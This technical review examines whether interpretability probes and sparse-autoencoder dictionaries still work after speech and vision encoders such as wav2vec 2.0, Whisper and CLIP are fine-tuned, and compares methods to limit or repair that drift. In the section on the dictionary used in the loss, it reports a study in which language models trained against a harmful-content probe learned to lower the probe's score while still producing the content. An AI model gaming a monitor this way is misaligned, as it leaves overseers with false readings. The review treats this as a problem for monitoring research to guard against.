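Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss for which the model predicts a character or a blank at every time step. The top layers changed most. In the 24-layer model, layers 19 to 24 carried more information about which word was spoken after fine-tuning, but information about phones (individual speech sounds) and word meaning did not always increase.

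The original top layers were a bad starting point for recognition. Resetting the top three of 12 layers to random weights before fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech lowered WER from 49.0% to 44.1%. A tool fitted to those layers therefore describes representations that recognition training benefits from overwriting.

*Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) found a similar pattern in w2v-BERT 2.0, fine-tuned to transcribe Garhwali, a language of northern India. The team trained a new linear probe to transcribe speech from each layer it tested. On the original encoder, the best probe was at layer 16 and had a word error rate of 85.8%, while the layer-24 probe transcribed almost nothing correctly. After fine-tuning, the layer-24 probe was the best, at 46.6%. The layer-4 probe improved by only nine points. The analysis covers a single training run.

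Layer 16 was the best layer to probe in the original encoder, but it no longer is after this fine-tuning. A probe refitted only at that layer could understate what the encoder has learned, so it is worth refitting at several layers.

The evidence on HuBERT, another speech encoder trained without transcripts, is less complete. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe: it predicts activations from known properties of the speech, then measures how much worse the prediction gets when one property is left out. Fine-tuning for speech recognition increased the contribution of words and syntax to the prediction in the large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

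*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) fine-tuned MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT, on two tasks. Learning to recognise phones barely changed which neurons fired for each phone, but learning to identify speakers made the activation patterns for gender and pitch much more distinct. A limited search found no study that compared WavLM, another speech encoder, before and after recognition training.

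### Whisper before and after training on dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by neurological damage. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (Yue, Kayande et al., 2025) tested whether Whisper-medium's encoder still separates dysarthric from typical speech after fine-tuning to transcribe dysarthric speakers. The best layer gave 94.4% accuracy before fine-tuning and 93.4% after. Accuracy changed little in the earliest and latest layers.

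The later layers' activations did change, since the mutual information between a layer's old and new activations fell steadily from the lower layers to the upper ones. Similar accuracy in the upper layers therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning left them unchanged.

Yue and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for every layer of each encoder, so their result shows that the information survived but doesn't show that an old classifier would still work. The best layer can also differ between the two encoders, while an old classifier has to be applied at the layer it was trained on.

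The accuracies may partly reflect speaker recognition. The dataset has 15 speakers, eight of them dysarthric, and the team split it by utterance while balancing the classes. The same speakers can therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and a classifier that recognises their voices will get the diagnosis right. Showing that the encoder separates the disorder rather than individual voices would require testing on new speakers. For comparison, always answering "typical" would score 65%.

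### Drift when a speech encoder trains with a language model

Shi, Wang and colleagues adapted Canary-Qwen to children's speech and measured CKA between the original and adapted encoders at each layer. When they trained the encoder, connector and decoder adapters together from the start, CKA was between 0.92 and 0.99 in every layer. When they trained the encoder adapters first, CKA stayed above 0.97 in layers 0 to 10 but fell as low as 0.82 in layers 23 to 31.

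The version whose upper layers changed more also had the lower word error rate. A team choosing between the two by error rate would pick that version, and would then have more reason to doubt tools built on layers near the encoder's output.

Both comparisons start from the released Canary-Qwen, so they measure the change from one further round of training on 22 hours of speech and leave out the earlier changes since the encoder's own pretraining. As with images, even a CKA of 0.99 doesn't show that a probe trained before fine-tuning is still valid.

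Joint training can also change what information is easy to read. Xie and colleagues studied two speech recognisers before and after joint training with a language model. They averaged each recording's activations over time, added the standard deviations, and compressed the result into a vector $u$. A second vector $P$ recorded how often each phone occurs in the transcript. Their phonetic score is

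$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_{uu}\,\det\Sigma_{PP}}{\det\Sigma_{[u,P]}}$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, with a small constant added to its diagonal. If $u$ and $P$ were single numbers with a correlation of 0.5, the score would be about 0.2 bits, ignoring that constant. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 1.2 bits. A related score measures how much $u$ reveals about the transcript's meaning beyond what the phones explain.

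In FireRedASR, the phonetic score fell during joint training and the meaning score rose. In Voxtral, which uses a Whisper encoder, both scores hardly changed. Xie and colleagues interpret FireRedASR's change as the encoder learning to rely more on likely wording and less on the sound, which could make the model more likely to invent text.

The scores use covariances recalculated for each encoder, so they work like refitted probes. A drop in score suggests that a phone probe trained before fine-tuning will also do worse, because it has to rely on the same information. Stable scores like Voxtral's don't show that the old probe still works.

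### Time frames and pooling

A speech encoder produces one vector per time frame. A frame lasts 20 milliseconds in wav2vec 2.0 and 40 milliseconds in Gemma 4's speech encoder, so a ten-second recording gives 500 vectors in the first and 250 in the second. A car horn lasting a fifth of a second accounts for only 2% of the vectors in either case. As with small objects in an image, an average over the whole recording can miss a change that affects only the horn's vectors.

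The method of combining frames (pooling) can decide whether a tool appears to have changed. Suppose a siren latent has these invented scores in four frames:

| Siren latent | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Mean of non-zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before fine-tuning, the latent fired selectively on the siren. It now fires throughout the clip, but its mean activation over the clip is the same, so a mean-pooled score doesn't show the change. A probe fitted before fine-tuning has to keep its original pooling, but checking the frame-level scores as well would reveal this fault.

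Information can also move in time. Pasad and colleagues point out that a layer may seem to lose information about a sound because attention has spread it beyond that sound's frames. CTC also tends to concentrate its predictions in short peaks. If the encoder marks a phone three frames earlier after fine-tuning than before, both the old probe and a refitted one could fail at the original frame. Testing the neighbouring frames shows whether the information has moved or been lost.

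Cosine similarity is harder to interpret for some speech encoders. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) measured how far noise and other disturbances moved the averaged output of eight frozen encoders. Distances for one version of wav2vec 2.0 were about a thousand times smaller than for the others, and the study excluded it from the comparison. Yang and colleagues had found that the activations of another version of wav2vec 2.0 point in a very narrow range of directions, which keeps cosine similarities high. As with image encoders, subtracting the original encoder's average activation before computing cosine similarity should help.

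Pooling also leaves only one row per recording, which can make a sample too small for CKA. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) compares versions of Whisper-small on 100 recordings. Two unrelated matrices of random noise of the same size would score about 0.88, so this comparison needs the shuffled control.

### Dictionaries for Whisper and HuBERT

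In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each dictionary has 6,144 latents, with an average of 50 active per frame. They used the released versions of both encoders, without fine-tuning.

The paper reports that over half the features are consistent across random seeds. Two latents count as the same if the frames where both fire make up more than half of the frames where either does. The published counts for a second seed cover HuBERT only, and the share depends heavily on the layer and the type of sound:

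| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Suppose the developers trained a new dictionary on a fine-tuned HuBERT and found that 30% of the old layer-12 latents had a match on street sounds. They could expect the same match rate without any fine-tuning.

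Labels for audio latents can be too vague to test. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues labelled some latents automatically, by having one model caption the sounds that activated them and another summarise the captions. A latent that fired on the syllable "ba" got the label "a man is speaking". If fine-tuning made that latent fire on "da" instead, the label would fit just as well.

Many audio properties are also spread over a large number of latents. Removing most information about a speaker's accent required suppressing about 2,000 of the 6,144 latents. So the encoder may still separate accents well even if one accent latent stops working after fine-tuning.

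Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used these dictionaries to stop Whisper from transcribing speech that isn't there. They again worked with unmodified encoders, this time Whisper-small and large-v3. A linear classifier found the latents that best predicted invented speech, and the team shifted 10 to 25 of them while the model ran. The table also gives error rates on English and Chinese speech, counted in words and characters respectively:

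| Model | Invented speech | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unmodified | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, dictionary inserted without steering | 72.6% | 3.7% | 30.4% |
| Small, steered at layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Large-v3, unmodified | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3, dictionary inserted without steering | 78.7% | 6.6% | 19.1% |
| Large-v3, steered at layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

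(The rows without steering are averages over inserting the dictionary at different layers.)

Steering removed most of the invented speech and made English transcription only modestly worse, but it made Chinese transcription useless. The dictionary caused part of that damage. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised Chinese errors before any steering, probably because the dictionary's training data included no Chinese speech.

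A dictionary can therefore fail on an unchanged encoder if the recordings are unlike those it learned from. This matters because developers usually fine-tune a speech encoder to handle a new language, accent or age group. Neither team ran its dictionaries on a fine-tuned encoder, but the AudioSAE dictionaries are public and should work as before in a system that keeps Whisper-small frozen.

If the driving assistant's developers fine-tune Whisper-small on Hindi, they should run the dictionary on the same Hindi recordings through both the original and the fine-tuned encoder. If they used English recordings as the baseline instead, they could blame fine-tuning for errors the dictionary would have made on Hindi anyway.

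## Limiting drift while the encoder trains

The driving assistant's developers may want the better answers that an updated encoder can give without losing the red-light probe and the labelled dictionary. They have several options between freezing the whole encoder and training it freely:

| Option | What it limits | Tools certain to give the same readings |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the early layers | which layers change | those on the frozen layers |
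| Keep a frozen encoder beside a trainable one | which encoder changes | those on the frozen encoder |
| Lower the learning rate | the size of each training step | none |
| Use low-rank updates | the number of directions in which a layer's update can act | none |
| Average the old and new weights | how far the final weights are from the old ones | none |
| Penalise changes in activations | how far activations move | none |
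| Penalise changes in dictionary terms | which latents become active | none |

The options without a guarantee can still prevent most of the damage, but developers have to test the tools afterwards. Most evidence on whether tools still work comes from CLIP fine-tuned as an image classifier. Studies that train the encoder jointly with a language decoder are mostly about robot control, and they measure how well the robot performs, not whether tools built before the training still work.

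### Freezing some layers, or one of two encoders

A layer's activations depend only on the image and the weights up to that layer. If the developers freeze everything up to layer 12 of a 24-layer encoder, every tool on those layers gives the same readings after training. Freezing only layers 13 to 24 would not guarantee this, because those layers would receive different inputs. Freezing early layers therefore suits a probe in the middle of the encoder but doesn't protect a dictionary on the last layer, where activations often change most.

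Some models have two encoders, and developers can freeze one of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, tested this in robot-control models that feed images through both DINOv2 and SigLIP into a language model. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks, SimplerEnv and LIBERO:

| Frozen encoder | SimplerEnv, familiar tasks | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar conditions | LIBERO, familiar tasks |
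|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73.0% |
| Both | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92.0% |

Freezing DINOv2 alone helped on both benchmarks, while freezing SigLIP alone helped on one and hurt on the other. The SimplerEnv averages cover only four familiar tasks and can depend heavily on one of them. With SigLIP frozen, the robot succeeded 90% of the time at moving an aubergine and 10% to 12% of the time at each of the other three tasks.

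Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, turned this into a general design. If a model has two encoders, they freeze one. If it has only one, they copy it, freeze the copy and join the two outputs:

$$z = [\,\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o)\,\|\,\phi_{\text{train}}(o)\,]$$

Here $o$ is the camera image and $\|$ means placing one vector after the other. In OpenVLA, which has two encoders, freezing one raised average success from 35.0% to 55.6%. Once the team also changed how the model writes out movements and added ordinary image questions to the training data, freezing one encoder raised success only from 78.2% to 78.5%. With randomised backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, it still raised success from 73.1% to 76.6%.

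For interpretability, this design has an advantage over running an old copy of the encoder only for the alert, because the decoder receives the frozen encoder's output and the old red-light probe therefore reads part of the assistant's input. The decoder might still rely on the trainable half. To check, the developers can replace the frozen half with its average over many frames and see whether answers about traffic lights get worse.

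Huang and colleagues say that dual encoders double memory and compute, but freezing one encoder in a model that already has two does not increase either.

Freezing a model's only encoder can hurt performance much more. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compared two robot-control versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed only in whether the encoder was frozen, and freezing it cut the SimplerEnv success rate by 40%. In Huang and colleagues' model, freezing both encoders improved success on the same benchmark, so the effect evidently depends on the model and training recipe.

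### Small steps and low-rank updates

A lower learning rate makes each step smaller but doesn't limit how far the encoder moves over a long run. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that higher rates improved CLIP's accuracy on the fine-tuning task but could greatly reduce it on other kinds of images. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task alone wasn't enough to identify the best settings. The driving assistant's developers should therefore run the old tools at each learning rate they try, instead of choosing a rate based on the assistant's answers and testing the tools at the end.

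LoRA, the usual low-rank method, keeps a layer's original matrix $W$ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has eight columns, the update can change the layer's output along at most eight directions, even if the output has 1,024 numbers. For an input $x$, the update changes the score of a probe with weights $w$ on that output by $w\cdot BAx$. The score stays the same if $w$ is at right angles to every column of $B$, but training may produce a column that points along $w$. LoRA limits the number of directions but not the size of the change, and updates in earlier layers also change this layer's output.

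In Xia's experiments on CLIP classifiers, LoRA learned traffic signs less well than training all the weights did, but it preserved much more of the original accuracy on other images. Training few parameters doesn't always keep drift small, and it didn't with the small encoder adapters in Canary-Qwen.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

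$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Wortsman and colleagues average the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when there is no reason to prefer another value. The result is a single encoder, so it takes no extra time to run. Both sets of weights come from the same starting point, and accuracy stays high along the line between them, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one.

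Morelli and colleagues applied CLIP's old dictionary to such an average and got an FVU of 0.65 and a feature overlap of 0.43. That is much better than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the dictionary still missed most of the variance, and its old labels would describe the averaged encoder poorly.

Averaging only the encoder's weights could break a multimodal assistant, because the connector and decoder were trained on the fine-tuned encoder's output. The developers would have to average those parts as well or train them further. Huang and colleagues describe a robot-control method, ReVLA, that gradually moves the vision encoder's weights back towards their pretrained values while the language model continues to adapt. If the weights return all the way, tools built on the original encoder work exactly as before, but the encoder loses what it learned during fine-tuning.

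### Penalising changes in activations

Another approach is to add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the original encoder. The penalty can apply to the weights or to the activations. Huang and colleagues limit the weights, holding the vision encoders close to their original values and allowing the later language layers to change more. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, argue for penalising activations, because two networks can have very different weights and still produce similar outputs. Their loss is

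$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Phi(x_i)-\Phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi_0(x_i)$ holds the original encoder's activations for image $x_i$, taken from several layers, $\Phi(x_i)$ holds the updated encoder's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original encoder has to run during training but not afterwards.

The team fine-tuned CLIP as an image classifier and then fitted new probes for other datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the average change in the new probes' accuracy in percentage points:

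| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | Penalty on weights | Penalty on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.9%, −3.8 | 98.2%, −0.9 | 98.2%, +1.3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.5%, −0.9 | 95.0%, +1.2 | 97.8%, +1.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.5%, −8.7 | 96.5%, −2.1 | 97.0%, −0.3 |

The activation penalty preserved at least as much information as the weight penalty, and on traffic signs it reduced accuracy far less. Because the probes were refitted, these results don't show that old probes would still work. But an activation penalty should help old probes, because keeping each activation close to its original value limits how much a probe's score can change. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied the penalty only to satellite images during training, activations on everyday photographs and traffic signs also stayed close to the originals.

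Morelli and colleagues tested a simpler version that penalises only the squared change in the encoder's final output, and the old dictionary's FVU hardly rose. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported that preserving the last layer alone doesn't effectively prevent forgetting, so the two studies disagree about how much a last-layer penalty achieves. Either way, such a penalty doesn't directly protect tools on earlier layers, because those layers can change as long as later ones compensate. The developers should penalise changes at each layer where they have a tool, including the patch vectors that the connector reads in a multimodal model.

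Robot-control researchers have tried related penalties in joint training. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) keeps a robot model's visual representations aligned with those of a general vision model and reports better performance in unfamiliar conditions. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) finds that alignment helps only if the reference model encodes information relevant to the robot's actions. Its method chooses the reference model on that basis and stops aligning partway through training.

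These choices make sense for a robot, but they may not keep interpretability tools valid. An encoder kept close to a different vision model can still move away from the encoder that the tools were fitted on. Stopping the penalty early also lets the encoder drift for the rest of training.

### How SAE-FT penalises changes in dictionary terms

A squared penalty treats all changes of the same size alike. Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to treat them differently, depending on what the old dictionary registers. It works as follows:

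1. Before fine-tuning, train a dictionary on the original encoder and freeze it.
2. For each training image, compute the original encoder's output $r^0$ and the updated encoder's output $r^{ft}$.
3. Run both through the dictionary to get the latents' scores, $s^0$ and $s^{ft}$.
4. Calculate the changes $\Delta r = r^{ft}-r^0$ and $\Delta s = s^{ft}-s^0$.
5. Add two penalties to the classification loss and update the encoder and classifier.

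The residual penalty measures the part of the change that the dictionary can't express:

$$L_{\text{resid}} = \lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2$$

$W_d$ is the dictionary's write-out matrix, so $W_d\,\Delta s$ is the change in the reconstruction. The penalty is zero if changes in the latents' scores fully account for the change in the output.

The addition penalty applies to latents that were inactive on the image before training:

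$$L_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,\lvert s_k^{ft}\rvert$$

Here $p$ is the number of latents, and $m_k$ is 1 if latent $k$ was active on the original encoder and 0 if it wasn't. A latent that was already active can become stronger or weaker without penalty. Because a Top-k dictionary has a fixed number of active latents, penalizing new ones also helps keep the old ones active.

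For example, take a dictionary with only two latents, "red traffic light" with direction $(1,0,0)$ and "brake light" with direction $(0,1,0)$, and let both be active whenever their score is positive. A frame with a red traffic light and no brake lights has the original output $(2, 0, 0.5)$, and the dictionary misses the last number. These are three possible changes of the same size:

| Output after training | What changed | Squared penalty | Residual penalty | Addition penalty |
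|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.5) | "red traffic light" became stronger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | "brake light" became active | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0, 1.5) | something outside the dictionary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SAE-FT adds little training time. On one A100 graphics processor, a training step took 346 milliseconds with SAE-FT, 345 with the squared penalty and 339 with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Tool validity and task performance together

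Morelli and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Results for unfamiliar images are averages over four test sets, which include sketches and photographs chosen because they are hard to classify.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on unfamiliar images | FVU of the old dictionary | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 |
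| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Squared penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Both penalties kept the dictionary valid and gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, although the accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers.

The squared penalty gets nearly all the benefit of SAE-FT. SAE-FT's accuracy is 0.1 points higher, which is within the variation between its training runs, and its FVU is slightly worse. SAE-FT adds control over which latents are active, and its higher overlap means that one or two more of the 16 active latents per image stay the same.

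That control doesn't extend to how strongly a latent fires. In one of Morelli and colleagues' examples, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT corrected the answer by strengthening the "pirate ship" latent and weakening the "schooner" latent, which stayed active. An alert with a fixed threshold on the "schooner" latent could stop triggering even though overlap stayed high. After SAE-FT, the driving assistant's developers would need to check every threshold, although the squared penalty discourages such changes.

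The case for SAE-FT is stronger when the encoder has more to learn. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP does very badly. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms and gives every species equal weight:

| Method | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
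| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| Squared penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

Averaging with the old weights gave up much of what CLIP had learned, and even the best choice of $\alpha$ raised WiSE-FT only to 44.8 and 33.1. SAE-FT beat the squared penalty by 1.5 points in familiar conditions and 3.4 in unfamiliar ones. The 3.4-point gap is suggestive but not certain, because SAE-FT's score in unfamiliar conditions had a standard deviation of 1.6 across three runs. The two penalties tied on FMoW, a satellite-image dataset where the original CLIP also does badly.

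The FVU and overlap figures come only from ImageNet, so the iWildCam results don't show whether the old dictionary stayed valid when the encoder had to change more. A team whose encoder must learn something very different should expect a harder trade-off than the ImageNet table suggests.

SAE-FT also depends on having a suitable dictionary. With 32 active latents per image instead of 16, accuracy on drawings and other renditions of objects fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, close to the 71.3% of ordinary fine-tuning. The team didn't readjust the penalty's strength for 32 latents, which may explain part of the drop.

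### When the dictionary in the loss is also the test

SAE-FT's low FVU and high overlap are open to a serious objection because Morelli and colleagues measured both with the same dictionary they had used in the loss. Training had rewarded the encoder for appearing unchanged when measured with that dictionary, so the dictionary was no longer an independent check.

The definitions show how direct the connection is. The new reconstruction error can be written as

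$$r^{ft}-W_d s^{ft} = (r^0-W_d s^0) + (\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s)$$

The first bracket is the old error, and the second is what the residual penalty pushes towards zero. If training succeeds, the error on each image stays the same, and FVU can hardly rise unless the activations' variance falls. The addition penalty similarly trains for something close to high overlap. Good FVU and overlap values on new images therefore show that the encoder met these targets there, but not that the labels are still right.

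A harmful change could escape both penalties. Suppose a frame contains a red traffic light and brake lights, and their latents score 2 and 1. If training swaps the scores, both latents stay active and the dictionary can express the whole change, so neither penalty applies. On a frame with a red light and no brake lights, the swap would trigger a penalty because it would activate a new latent. But cars often queue at red lights, so dashcam footage may contain few such frames to discourage the swap.

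Using a fixed tool in the loss can make its readings unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained language models to lower a fixed probe's score for harmful content, and the models learned to lower the score while still producing that content. SAE-FT creates less pressure of this kind because it rewards keeping the dictionary's readings the same, which the original encoder already does. Training favors a change that the dictionary doesn't detect only if that change also improves classification.

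CLIP's original text classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of probes that played no part in the loss, still worked after SAE-FT. Its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.2%, compared with 70.4% after the squared penalty and 63.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, ImageNet covers the CIFAR-100 categories, so this is weaker evidence about properties absent from the fine-tuning data. It also doesn't test the dictionary's labels.

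The squared penalty largely avoids the problem. It uses no dictionary, so the FVU of 0.23 was measured with a tool that had no influence on training. It also restricts the activations directly, which should help any existing or future tool at that layer.

Developers who do use SAE-FT can hold a second dictionary out of training. Before fine-tuning, they train two dictionaries on the original encoder, with different random seeds and different images, and use only one in the loss. Afterwards, they test both. These FVUs are invented:

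| Dictionary | Original encoder | Changed encoder, good result | Changed encoder, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the loss | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Held out | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The bad result means the encoder has adapted to one particular dictionary. A good result is weaker evidence if both dictionaries learned nearly the same directions, because they would then miss the same changes in the encoder. As a further check, old probes for properties such as "red light", also held out of the loss, can be tested on labelled frames.

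Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried the same remedy with probes on a text-only language model, Gemma-3-1B. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments, adding a penalty to the loss whenever a probe detected toxicity, and left other probes out of the loss.

| Probes | AUC without the penalty | AUC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the loss | 0.974 | 0.942–0.958 |
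| Held out | 0.957 | 0.943–0.947 |
| Refitted afterwards | 0.958 | 0.957–0.973 |

Accuracy fell slightly less for the held-out probes than for those in the training loss, and barely fell for refitted probes. In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz used a single probe only to choose which answers the model should prefer. That probe then had an AUC of 0.977, while held-out probes had 0.938, so testing only the probe used in training would have given too favourable a result. The gap disappeared when they used ten probes. They did only one training run per condition and describe the results as noisy.

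A limited search found no study that tested a held-out dictionary on a vision encoder after this kind of training. The test would add little work, since Morelli and colleagues trained a dictionary in 14 minutes once they had stored the ImageNet activations.

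## Refitting or translating the tools after training

Suppose the driving assistant's developers have trained the encoder, and their tests show that the red-light probe and the dictionary no longer work on it. They can refit the tools, translate the new activations into the old ones, or train new tools. This table lists the repairs roughly in order of cost:

| Repair | What it needs | When it fails |
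|---|---|---|
| Recentre and rescale the activations | unlabelled frames run through both encoders | the encoder's directions have rotated |
| Refit the probe | labelled frames run through the changed encoder | a linear probe can't read the property any more |
| Map new activations to old ones | many unlabelled frames run through both encoders | the changed encoder no longer separates the property |
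| Continue training the old dictionary | activations from the changed encoder | latents come to represent something else |
| Train a new dictionary | more activations from the changed encoder | old labels have no latent to attach to |
| Train one dictionary on both encoders (a crosscoder) | very many paired activations | latents found in only one encoder are hard to interpret |

A limited search found no study that used a map, continued dictionary training or a crosscoder to repair tools on a fine-tuned vision or audio encoder. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and the closest vision study mapped between versions of CLIP for a different purpose.

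### Simple corrections and refitted probes

The cheapest repair gives each number in the activation its old average and spread back:

$$y'_j = \bar x_j + \frac{\sigma_{x,j}}{\sigma_{y,j}}\,(y_j-\bar y_j)$$

Here $\bar x_j$ and $\sigma_{x,j}$ are the average and standard deviation of number $j$ on the original encoder, and $\bar y_j$ and $\sigma_{y,j}$ are the same on the changed one. If the average fell from 1 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1, a new value of 1.5 becomes 3. This rescaling repairs thresholds that failed because the activations shifted or shrank. It doesn't help after a rotation like the 90-degree one in the earlier four-frame example. There, the number that used to reflect red lights reflects wet roads instead, and adjusting its average and spread doesn't change that.

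Refitting the probe works even if fine-tuning has rotated the encoder's features. The developers need labelled frames to test the old probe anyway, so refitting is usually the best repair for one or two probes. It takes much more work if they have dozens of probes or nobody kept the labelled frames.

### Deriving a map from new activations to old ones

A linear map can repair every probe at a layer at once, without labels. The developers run the same images through both encoders and subtract each encoder's average activation. Row $i$ of $X$ then holds the original activation for image or patch $i$, and row $i$ of $Y$ holds the new one. They look for the matrix $A$ that brings $YA$ as close as possible to $X$:

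$$\min_A \lVert YA-X\rVert_F^2$$

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$2Y^\top(YA-X)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A=(Y^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top X$$

*Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) uses the same least-squares formula to translate word vectors from one model to another. Using an old tool on a new activation $y$, written as a row, means giving the tool $\bar x + (y-\bar y)A$ as input.

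If an old probe has weights $w$, its weights on the centred new activations become

$$Aw = (Y^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top (Xw)$$

$Xw$ contains the old probe's scores on the original encoder, without the constant terms. The formula is therefore equivalent to fitting new weights to those scores by least squares. The scores serve as the new probe's training labels for the frames and include any mistakes the old probe makes.

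The rotation-only version, called Procrustes, requires $A$ to be a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q=I$, which can rotate or reflect activations but not stretch them. Because $Q$ preserves lengths, $\lVert YQ\rVert_F=\lVert Y\rVert_F$, and the error is

$$\lVert YQ-X\rVert_F^2=\lVert Y\rVert_F^2+\lVert X\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top Y^\top X)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the best $Q$ makes the trace as large as possible. Writing the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$ gives

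$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z), \qquad Z=V^\top Q^\top U$$

$Z$ also preserves lengths, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives $Q=UV^\top$.

Procrustes is harder to overfit than least squares because it has about half as many free parameters (about 524,000 versus 1,049,000 for activations of 1,024 numbers). But it can't undo changes that stretch the activations unevenly. A rotation with uniform scaling leaves CKA at 1, so Procrustes couldn't fully reverse the fine-tuning that Morelli and colleagues studied, which lowered CKA to 0.40. A least-squares map might recover more.

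### A map that works and one that cannot

The table uses the same four frames as before. The old probe has weights $(1,0)$ and predicts a red light when its score is positive. In the first case, training rotates the activations by 90 degrees. In the second, the encoder stops distinguishing red lights and represents only whether the road is wet.

| Frame | Original | After rotation | Mapped back | After collapse | Mapped back |
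|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light, dry road | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| red light, wet road | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| no red light, dry road | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| no red light, wet road | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

For the rotation, the formula gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0&-4\\16&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

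This restores every activation exactly, so the old probe gets four frames right instead of two. Procrustes gives the same matrix. If training had also tripled the wet-road number, Procrustes would still repair the probe, but a "wet road" latent would score three times too high. Least squares would correct both the probe and the latent's score.

After the collapse, $Y^\top Y$ has no inverse, because the second number is always zero. Using the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, gives the last column, where the probe scores 0 on every frame. No other map could do better, because frames with and without a red light now have identical activations. If the red-light number had shrunk to 1% of its size instead of vanishing, a map could multiply it by 100, but this would also multiply any noise in it by 100.

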